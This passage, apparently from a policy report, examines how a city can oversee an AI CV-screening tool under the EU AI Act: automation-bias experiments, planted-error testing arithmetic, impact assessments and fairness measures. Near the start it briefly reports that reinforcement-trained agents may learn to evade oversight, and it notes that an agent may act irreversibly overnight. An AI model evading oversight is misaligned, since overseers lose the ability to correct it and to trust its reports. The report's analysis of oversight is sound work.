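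If the city's agent works overnight, it could assess 200 CVs, send 80 rejections and book 20 interviews, 300 actions in all, before a recruiter arrives in the morning. The recruiter can then stop the agent but cannot unsend the emails. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain why the usual controls suit agents badly. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if somebody has anticipated those events. Rolling the system back requires a safe earlier state, and some actions are irreversible. They conclude that Article 14(4) assumes a degree of control that is hard to achieve with agents, because people would have to follow the system's behaviour in real time.

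Nannini and colleagues also warn that an agent trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, may learn to evade oversight. The city therefore needs logs that the agent cannot alter, rather than relying only on the agent's account of what it did overnight.

Oversight of recruitment is still possible despite these difficulties. Of the 300 actions, the 80 rejections do most of the harm if they are wrong, and the city can require a person to approve them before the agent sends them. At two minutes each, this would take a recruiter 2 hours and 40 minutes. A single button that approved all 80 at once would save that time but recreate the problem of the hurried recruiter. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work independently. For decisions about people's jobs, the law leaves the city little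 choice but to accept this drawback.

### Effective oversight or only the means for it

Lawyers can read Article 14 as a duty to provide tools or as a duty to achieve results. The argument for the first, narrower reading is based on the article's verbs. The provider must design a system that people "can" effectively oversee, and the overseers must be "enabled" to understand it and intervene. On this reading, a vendor that supplies clear scores, warnings and an override button has complied, even if a city's recruiters never use them.

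Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that the Act does not require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. In their view, the duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly cover complex oversight mechanisms, and the duty to monitor only requires deployers to observe the system passively and suspend its use if a risk appears.

This reading seems too generous to deployers. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate steps to ensure that they follow the instructions. Article 26(3) then protects their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures. This freedom would make little sense if deployers could ignore the measures. More plausibly, the city must carry them out but can choose how, for example by deciding which recruiters read the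 low-ranked CVs. Gardhouse and colleagues are still right that the text gives little detail, and vague instructions from the vendor would leave the city with little to implement.

The word "effectively" also restricts how a provider can design a system. If trained recruiters with plenty of time keep missing the same errors because of how the screen presents the scores, their results are evidence of poor design, and the provider can hardly claim that people can effectively oversee the tool. But one missed error proves little, because the Act does not require oversight to catch every mistake. The EDPS sets a higher standard, defining effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An authority could use that definition to decide what to investigate, but would need to base a finding of infringement on the Act's articles.

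### Who answers when oversight fails

Responsibility depends on the cause of the failure. The vendor is responsible for a badly designed screen, and the city is responsible under Article 26(2) if it has not trained its recruiters. Both can be at fault in the same case.

The GDPR places the main responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. That will normally be the city, even if the vendor runs the software on its behalf. SCHUFA's position was different because it calculated credit scores for its own business. A vendor that kept its own database of job seekers and sold scores to many employers would be in a position much closer to SCHUFA's, and might be responsible for the scores as its own automated decisions.

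The AI Act places the duty of oversight on the deploying organisation, not on the individual recruiter. The Dutch authority also warns organisations against shifting responsibility for the whole process onto their reviewers. Employers may be tempted to do so because the recruiter's name is on the decision and the recruiter could have changed it. An examiner who finds a missed error should therefore ask how many files the recruiter had to read that day and who set that number.

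## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Training records and time stamps can show that the city's recruiters had the means to question the CV tool, but an examiner has to measure their decisions to find out whether they catch its mistakes. Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong result, which researchers call undercorrection, or by overturning a correct one, which is overcorrection. Automation bias leads to undercorrection, but overcorrection can do as much damage.

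### Two hiring experiments with different results

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the experiment closest to the city's situation. The participants were 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. A personnel professional earned more if the person they "hired" had solved more sums.

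About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants with an AI which kind it was, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this weak influence still changed the overall result. Participants without AI favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

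Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. Many overrode the fair AI to choose applicants who matched their own preferences, so an examiner can't treat frequent disagreement with the software as a sign of good oversight. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

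An American experiment found much stronger deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), they filled 16 different jobs from among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. They picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when the AI was racially biased, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

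The studies' designs may explain much of the difference. The American participants had no reason to prefer one candidate over another, so the AI's advice could decide their choice. The European professionals had preferences and a financial interest in the outcome. The American result also shows a limit of case-by-case review. When candidates are equally qualified, choosing the one the AI recommends is not a mistake in any single case, so the bias appears only when someone compares selection rates across groups.

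### Which errors people miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested reviewers on a task with clear right answers. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the supposed AI suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

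| Type of error | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| A spelling mistake, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

On one table the suggestion was right, but recognising this required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The same pattern would be worrying in recruitment, where a recruiter may notice that the CV tool has misread a date but miss that it has undervalued a foreign diploma, an error more likely to cause systematic unfairness.

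The effort of correcting an error also affected participants' decisions. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group let more errors through but also overturned fewer sound suggestions, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. A city that requires written justification for overrides but not for acceptances can expect reviewers to override fewer suggestions, both wrong and right.

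People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected correct suggestions more often. Offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because the amount was too small or because participants were already trying hard.

Online workers may be poor stand-ins for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work that matched their jobs, and the studies with a similar design that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it.

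Expertise does not fully protect reviewers from being misled by AI errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

The evidence on haste is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that its effect depends on the task. In the emissions experiment, participants who took longer caught more errors once the researchers had adjusted for other differences, but they also saw more errors that did not exist. The recruiter with 20 seconds per file probably needs more time to read a CV carefully, but an examiner shouldn't assume that more time alone ensures a careful reading.

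### Evidence from real decisions

Field data are harder to interpret because usually nobody knows which of the system's results were wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports early statistics showing that staff at the Polish job centres changed the algorithm's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. This low override rate was not a sign of confidence in the system, since in an official evaluation 44% of the job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

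Practice also varied from office to office, so heavy workloads and fear of supervisors were not the only influences. In many offices the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) concludes from her study of the scheme that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape what caseworkers do, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking. If she is right, a test held outside normal working conditions will overestimate how well the same people perform at work.

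Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. Officers went along with its advice 95% of the time, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites. Like the override rate, that figure alone doesn't measure how carefully the officers reviewed each case.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence does not support the assumption that people can do this effectively. Reviewers follow bad advice, and when they depart from the algorithm they often make the result worse. In his view, such policies also do harm, because they give agencies a reason to adopt faulty tools and someone to blame when the tools fail.

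One exception comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened calls about suspected child abuse or neglect saw a risk score for each case. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong for a time, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of the research, attributes the better results to the staff's freedom to consider additional information and override the system. It adds that this works best with people who have experience making such decisions without an automated system. The city's recruiters would meet that condition today, but a recruiter who joins in 2030 may never have drawn up a shortlist without software.

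### The arithmetic of a planted-error test

Airport security software inserts fictional images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screeners whether they noticed. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions. An examiner can use such exercises to test reviewers on cases where the right answer is known in advance, which ordinary field data don't provide.

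Suppose the examiner prepares 1,000 CVs, each with a recommendation to interview or reject, and makes 50 of the recommendations wrong. The recruiters review them all with these results:

| | Recruiters accept | Recruiters overturn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound recommendations | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Total | 947 | 53 | 1,000 |

The recruiters increased the number of errors from 50 to 73. They overturned 53 recommendations, but only 15 of those changes (28%) corrected an error, and the other 38 introduced new ones. Overturning 5.3% of the recommendations still looks like active review, and the recruiters' 94.7% rate of agreement with the tool was almost exactly the rate in the Spanish audit.

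Each correction removes one error, and each sound result overturned adds one. With 15 corrections, review reduces the number of errors only if the recruiters overturn fewer than 15 of the 950 sound results, or about 1.6%. They overturned 4%, so review increased the number of errors.

The general rule needs three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the tool's results that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of sound results that they overturn. Review reduces errors if:

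*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

This condition is harder to meet when the tool is better, because reviewers have fewer errors to find and more sound results to spoil. The next table applies the same recruiters' rates, 30% and 4%, to tools of different quality.

| Wrong results per 1,000 | Corrected | Sound results overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 38 | 73 |
| 100 | 30 | 36 | 106 |
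| 200 | 60 | 32 | 172 |

These recruiters are useful only if the tool is wrong in at least about 12% of cases. An update that makes the tool more accurate could therefore make their reviews harmful, even if they behave exactly as before.

### How certain the result is

Fifty planted errors are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. Catching 15 of them gives an observed rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 44%. An examiner could not conclude from these results that these recruiters are worse at catching errors than a neighbouring city's, who caught 20.

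The false alarm rate is more precise because it is based on 950 cases. Its interval runs from about 2.9% to 5.4%. Even at the favourable end of both ranges, the recruiters would correct 22 errors and overturn 28 sound results, so we can be fairly confident that review made things worse in this example.

If the recruiters caught 3 of only 10 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. If they caught 150 of 500, the range would narrow to about 26% to 34%. A small city can't plant 500 errors in one round, so it would have to combine results from several months or employers. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. If three recruiters handled all 1,000 CVs, the examiner would learn a good deal about those three but much less about their colleagues.

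### Choosing the errors

The examiner first needs to know that the 950 "sound" recommendations are correct. If they come unchecked from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, about 48 of them will be wrong, and a recruiter who correctly flags one will look careless. It is safer to use cases on which several experienced recruiters agreed without seeing the tool's output.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that automation bias is hard to establish when the correct outcome is disputed. In hiring, the reviewer must consider discrimination law, which does not reduce fairness to a single statistical measure. The test should therefore use errors that hardly anyone would defend, such as rejecting an applicant for lacking a licence that their CV lists.

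But a test with only obvious mistakes would overstate how well the recruiters catch errors. At the rates found in the emissions experiment, they might catch four fifths of the misread dates but less than a third of the errors that require judgement. The planted errors should resemble the tool's known failures, and the examiner should report the detection rate for each type separately.

The position of planted errors in the candidate list also matters. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers may properly consider a successful candidate's score and answers, while a manager approves the rejection of low-scored candidates with a click. If the examiner plants errors only among the recommended applicants, the test will miss the rejections, where review is weakest.

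The proportion of errors in the test should also be close to the proportion in real work. People pay less attention when they rarely see an error, so recruiters who find one in every third CV will be more alert than on a normal day. If the examiner needs more errors for statistical reasons, it is better to lengthen the test than to raise the proportion of errors.

### Whether the recruiters should know

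Recruiters who know that today's files contain planted errors will read them more carefully than usual. A secret test gives a more realistic result, but it may destroy their trust if they find out, especially if a manager uses the result to punish someone. Staff who fear punishment may also start overturning the AI system's outputs just to be seen doing so.

A reasonable compromise is to tell recruiters that tests happen at unpredictable times, without saying which cases are false. Airport screeners are tested in much the same way. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The employer should agree beforehand to use the results to judge the workload, the screen and the training before judging any individual.

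To measure automation bias, the examiner needs a comparison, because a recruiter might have made the same mistake without the tool. The examiner can give half of the recruiters the same CVs without recommendations. Another method, which *Stuck on Suggestions* takes from medical research, is to record each person's own judgement, then show them the AI's output and count how often wrong advice replaces a correct first answer. This second method can isolate the effect of the advice, but making people decide first is also a remedy for automation bias, so the test may underestimate how many errors get through when recruiters see the score from the start.

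### Protecting applicants and weighing harms

No real applicant should lose a chance because of the test. The examiner can use invented CVs or, if data protection law allows it, old ones from closed rounds with the names and other identifying details changed. In a live round, someone outside the recruitment team has to remove invented applicants before the city invites anyone, so that they don't take up places on the shortlist. It would be wrong to lower a real applicant's score and hope the recruiter notices.

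The simple count gives every error the same weight, which few applicants would accept. A suitable person who is rejected loses the chance of a job, while interviewing an unsuitable person wastes an hour of the city's time and may take an interview place from someone else.

Suppose that 12 of the 15 corrections gave interviews to suitable applicants and the other 3 rejected unsuitable ones. Of the 38 sound results that the recruiters overturned, 30 gave interviews to unsuitable applicants and 8 rejected suitable ones. Review then led to 4 fewer wrongful rejections and 27 more unnecessary interviews. The total number of errors still rises by 23, but a city would reasonably keep the reviewers if it considered a wrongful rejection more than 6.75 times (27/4) as bad as an unnecessary interview.

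The city should choose these weights before it sees the results, since otherwise it can pick whichever ratio makes its arrangements look good. It should also check who the 8 newly rejected applicants are. If most of them are over 50, there is a serious problem even if the overall balance is acceptable.

### Comparing the remedies

Having recruiters decide before they see the tool's output has the best experimental support of the common remedies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its summary of earlier research, lists this among the techniques that reduce over-reliance, and Green also considers it promising. But recruiters must then read every CV properly, which takes up much of the time the city bought the tool to save. Deciding first also does nothing about a recruiter's own prejudices, which were a large part of the problem in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

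Evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers more information helps them catch errors. The EDPS recommends confidence scores, which estimate how likely each result is to be correct. These scores can direct reviewers to errors only if results that are likely to be wrong get low scores. If a recruitment tool undervalues foreign diplomas but gives those results high scores, the scores would steer recruiters away from the errors.

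Explanations can also make decisions worse. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS cites, wrong treatment recommendations with simple explanations led to significantly less accurate choices. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. For the CV tool, "no driving licence found on page 2" is therefore a better explanation than a chart of weighted factors, because the recruiter can look at page 2.

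The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how the city handles disagreement. Suppose two recruiters work independently, and each catches 30% of errors and wrongly overturns 4% of sound results. If either can overturn a recommendation alone, they will on average correct 25.5 of the 50 errors but spoil 74.5 sound results, leaving 99 errors. If both must agree, they will correct only 4.5 and spoil 1.5, leaving 47. That is slightly better than the 50 errors left with no reviewers, but it takes twice the work of using one reviewer.

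Real pairs will be less independent than this, since both recruiters see the same ranking and may share blind spots. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person checks the first one's decision, from parallel review, where neither knows the other's answer. Parallel review better prevents one reviewer from influencing the other. The city could spend less by sending only the 53 overturned recommendations to a second recruiter. These are worth checking because 38 of the overturns were mistakes, but this would not catch the 35 errors that the first recruiter accepted.

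Rotating staff has the weakest evidence. The EDPS takes the idea from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who proposes limited terms for people in supervisory roles so that they do not become too close to the provider or their institution. His argument about independence is sensible, but it does not show that a rotated recruiter catches more errors. Frequent rotation could make detection worse if it replaces people who know how the tool usually behaves, and experience seems to have been one of the Allegheny staff's strengths.

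Training can help if it exposes reviewers to the system's real mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which such direct exposure reduced automation bias, and it is more useful than a general warning. Planted errors with immediate feedback provide this exposure during normal work, so the city could use the test as continuing training. It would then need new kinds of errors for each measurement, because recruiters will learn to recognise the old ones.

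### What to do when review fails

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. Green would require a government agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to submit its justification to public review, before adopting the algorithm.

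In the example, removing the recruiters would reduce the errors from 73 to 50. It would also make the rejections solely automated, which the GDPR restricts, and leave nobody to consider circumstances missing from the CV. It would be better to find out why the recruiters overturned 38 sound recommendations. They may have been reacting to a confusing score, in which case the vendor can change the screen, or following an unwritten preference for local applicants, a problem that existed before the software.

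The city could also drop the ranking and have people read every application. It should test this with the same 1,000 CVs, because recruiters working without the ranking also make mistakes, and might make more than 73.

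## Examining effects on fundamental rights and the public interest

The city had to decide how much worse a wrongful rejection is than an unnecessary interview before it could say whether its recruiters did more good than harm. The city cannot settle this by testing, because the answer depends on what it thinks it owes its applicants. Similar choices come up throughout the procedure, and different people make them.

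| Choice | Who makes it | For the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses to ban or restrict | The European Parliament and the Council | Recruitment is lawful but high-risk |
| How to measure accuracy and bias | The vendor, with some help from standards | Whether to compare error rates or selection rates |
| Whether and how to use the system | The city | Which vacancies, and with what safeguards |
| Whether a disadvantage is justified | Authorities and, finally, courts | Whether the tool may select fewer women than men |

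In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act*, 2026), the legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac describes the AI Act's dual rationale of product safety and fundamental rights. The two are hard to combine because a manufacturer can test a lift before selling it, but a CV-ranking tool's effect on equality depends partly on who applies and what the employer does with the ranking. The Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out their own assessment.

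### Who must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires a written assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before the first use of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

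The city must assess the CV tool's effects on fundamental rights because it is a public body. A supermarket chain using the same tool does not have to, although a rejected applicant loses just as much. The chain will usually still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, since the tool profiles people and can seriously affect them. Public bodies face stricter rules because people often cannot go elsewhere. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) gives public benefits and asylum as examples of areas where AI can profoundly affect rights. The lack of alternatives is a weaker reason in recruitment, where the city is one employer among many.

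The duty applies from 2 December 2027. If the city already uses the tool by then and the design does not change, it may have until 2 August 2030, the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. The legislators can hardly have wanted to exempt the public systems that have been running longest, although a city might argue that it never has to assess such a tool because Article 27 concerns only the first use.

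### The six required parts

| Required content | A useful answer from the city | An answer that should worry an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the city will use the system | The tool ranks applicants for office jobs, and a recruiter reads each CV before any rejection | "Supports recruitment" |
| Period and frequency of use | About 30 vacancies a year for two years | "As needed" |
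| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially older people and those with foreign diplomas or career breaks | The recruiters who use the tool |
| Specific risks of harm to them | The vendor's tests show six times as many errors for applicants over 50 | "Possible bias" |
| How the city carries out human oversight | Who reviews the ranking, how many files they get and who can stop the tool | The name of the head of personnel |
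| What happens if the risks materialise | The city suspends the tool, rereads the rejected CVs and answers complaints | "We will contact the vendor" |

The fourth part depends on what the vendor disclosed in the instructions for use, so an examiner should read the assessment alongside those instructions and the technical file.

The fifth part must describe how the city implements oversight "according to the instructions for use". This counts against the view of Gardhouse and colleagues that deployers need not carry out the measures that providers specify, because the city could hardly describe how it implements measures it was free to ignore.

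The city may rely on an earlier assessment from a similar case, or on one by the vendor. That could save a small town a lot of work, but a vendor cannot know how many files each recruiter will get. The city must update the assessment if it considers that any of the six parts has changed, for example because it has started using the tool to choose trainees.

Article 27 sets no limit on acceptable risk. The city must send its results to the market surveillance authority, but it can start using the tool without the authority's approval. The authority may waive the notification if, for exceptional reasons such as public security, it has allowed a system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment.

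A national authority may also be unable to fine the city for breaching Article 27. The Act's list of infringements that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover does not include that article, so the power to fine depends on national law. By contrast, the amended Act lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision.

### The draft template

On 16 November 2026, the AI Office published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, it follows the order of Article 27, and FRA contributed to it. An explanatory notice covers which deployers need an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to test the draft on one of their systems.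 Once the AI Office finalises the questionnaire, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will help them fill it in.

ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, asked for meaningful public consultation during the template's development and for guidance on conducting the assessments. The Commission is now consulting the public, but on a text its staff have already drafted.

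A fixed form makes it easier for an authority to compare assessments. If 200 cities use similar recruitment tools and only 12 mention older applicants, the authority can ask the other 188 whether they considered them. A fixed form also makes it easier for staff to copy a neighbouring city's answers. If two cities describe their recruiters in identical words, the authority would have good reason to visit.

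The 2026 amendments also let the city refer to the relevant parts of its GDPR data protection assessment or copy them into this one. This makes sense for the description of the process, which would be much the same in both documents, but it works less well for risks. A data protection assessment that deals mainly with leaks and storage periods will not show the authority whether older applicants lose interviews. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two assessments in a single 64-page form, with a separate test of whether each one is necessary.

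### Rating the risks

Article 27 requires the city to identify risks but gives no method for rating them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one for EU-funded researchers. It is expert advice, not official guidance, but Mantelero aligned it with the AI Act. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately. They do not use numeric scores or average the results across rights.

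The ban on averaging is sensible. Suppose the city rated the CV tool from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst, and gave it 1 for privacy, 2 for data protection, 1 for access to a remedy and 4 for discrimination. The average would be 2, which looks moderate, but good data security doesn't help an applicant who is denied an interview because of her age.

Deployers can also use free software from APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the software rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Such tools make assessments more consistent, but assessors still have to decide whether a risk is "high" or "very high", and they may disagree in good faith.

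### The Dutch assessment and HUDERIA

Two older methods go further than Article 27 in some respects. Researchers at Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A team of lawyers, data specialists and managers works through four sets of questions: why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and techniques it will use, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights it could affect. For each right, the team considers how serious the interference is, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a milder method would also achieve it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

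HUDERIA is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI committee of the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. Assessors study the context, consult the people affected, rate the risks and plan how to reduce them. They rate each harm by its gravity, how many people it would affect, whether it can be reversed, and its probability.

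| | Article 27 | Dutch assessment | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding on certain deployers from December 2027 | A method, not an EU duty | Non-binding guidance |
| Starting point | The process in which the deployer will use the system | Why the organisation wants an algorithm | The context, and whether AI suits the problem |
| Scope | Fundamental rights | Public values and fundamental rights | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
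| People affected | The deployer must identify them | A team may include citizens or interest groups | Consultation is a separate stage |

Under Article 27, the city can describe the CV tool's risks and safeguards without explaining why it needs the tool. Under the Dutch method, someone would have to explain why software should rank 400 applications that the staff could read themselves. An examiner cannot insist on that explanation under Article 27, but can under the GDPR, which allows only necessary processing of personal data.

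The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it but does not place duties directly on companies. These countries must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Article 16 requires the countries to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing risks, and to take account of the views of people affected where appropriate. They must also provide remedies and effective oversight, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

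The convention leaves countries more freedom over other private companies and exempts national security. It does not require anyone to use HUDERIA. The EU signed the convention in 2024 and intends to implement it mainly through the AI Act, so it is unlikely to add much to what EU law already offers the city's applicants.

### How equality bodies obtain AI Act files

Suppose the rejected applicant aged 56 complains to her country's equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination. The body needs the vendor's test results broken down by age. Article 77 gives such bodies access to information and documents under the AI Act if they need them for their work. The article has applied since August 2026, but the vendor does not need a complete technical file until December 2027.

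The equality body must now send its request for documents to the market surveillance authority. Under the original text, it could request them directly and only had to inform that authority. The European Parliament and Council require the authority to grant access "without undue delay" and to get the documents from the vendor or the city if necessary. They also extended the right of access from documentation to information in general, and require electronic files to be machine-readable. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can still ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

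The new route has practical advantages. An equality body with ten lawyers and no engineers may not know which documents to request or notice that one is missing, while a market surveillance authority should. The vendor deals with one authority instead of several. The two bodies must also help each other, so a complaint about one rejected applicant can alert the authority to a fault that affects thousands.

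But it also adds a step, and the law sets no deadline in days. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has only two months to claim compensation from the employer. The authority might also dispute whether the equality body really needs a document, or have too few staff to answer. In a country with no working authority, the equality body has nobody to ask. Where a minister is the authority, as in Hungary, an equality body investigating the government has to ask that minister for the files.

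The legislators answer that the equality body keeps all its other powers, including any power to demand information directly from a company. Data protection authorities have such a power under the GDPR, so the new, indirect route should make little difference to them. Equality bodies' powers have varied widely, but two 2024 EU directives required countries to let them investigate and obtain information by June 2026. Where a country has done this properly, the new route is a useful addition. Elsewhere it may be the equality body's only way to get the file, so delays will do the most harm there.

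If the AI Office supervises the vendor, the equality body faces another difficulty in getting information for a discrimination case. Information that the Office collects with its investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. Sharing it with the equality body is probably lawful because Article 77 is part of the Act, but a vendor could contest this.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

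To find out whether the CV tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, someone has to know which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 4a makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which the legislators call a substantial public interest. The exception already applies, so vendors can use it to prepare for 2027.

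All six conditions must hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
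- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system. The city may therefore run its own test, but Article 4a does not require it to. The vendor of a high-risk system has a separate duty to look for bias in its data.

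Age and sex are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so neither the vendor nor the city needs to rely on Article 4a to compare results for women and men. Ordinary data protection rules still apply. An examiner should not accept the ban on processing sensitive data as an excuse for not breaking results down by age.

On a strict reading, the ban on access by other parties prevents the city from sending its applicants' ethnicity data to the vendor, and the vendor from passing its own data to an outside consultant. Each would have to test alone, although the vendor knows the software and the city has the real applicants' data. They could still exchange summary results that identify nobody. The duty to delete is also a problem because an organisation that has corrected a bias may need to collect new data to check whether it has returned.

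### The same results, fair and unfair

Even with perfect data, the vendor has to decide what counts as bias. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for office jobs. By the vendor's definition, 200 of the women and 400 of the men are qualified. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 160 of 200 | 320 of 400 |
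| Unqualified applicants selected | 80 of 800 | 60 of 600 |
| All applicants selected | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 67% | 84% |

People can interpret the same results differently. The vendor can say that the tool is fair because a qualified woman has the same chance of being selected as a qualified man. A women's organisation can reply that men overall are more than one and a half times as likely to be selected as women. An employer may care most about the last row, where a third of the selected women are unqualified, compared with a sixth of the selected men.

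Better software would not end the disagreement. A perfect tool would select all the qualified applicants and nobody else. That would be 20% of women and 40% of men, an even wider gap. To select the same total of 620 people at equal rates, the city would have to take 310 from each group. Even the best tool would then select at least 110 unqualified women and reject at least 90 qualified men.

Error rates can appear equal only because of how the vendor defines "qualified". Suppose the vendor counts only uninterrupted work experience, and so wrongly classes 100 capable women with career breaks as unqualified. The tool selects 10 of them, the same 10% rate as for other applicants classed as unqualified. Counting these women correctly brings the number of qualified women to 300, of whom the tool selects 170, or 57%, compared with 80% of the qualified men.

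The choice therefore depends on what the city wants to achieve. Equal error rates make sense if it trusts the definition and wants to treat equally qualified people alike, while equal selection rates make more sense if it suspects that the definition reflects past discrimination. An examiner cannot call either option a technical mistake, but can require the vendor to explain the choice.

### What EU discrimination law says

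EU law does not prescribe a fairness measure. It distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, from indirect discrimination, which is applying an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Direct discrimination is lawful only under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job.

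A court would probably start with the selection rates, for which there is no fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met a condition for protection against dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice thought this difference was not, on the face of it, considerable, although a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The women's rate in that case was 89% of the men's, whereas in the example women are selected at only 63% of the men's rate.

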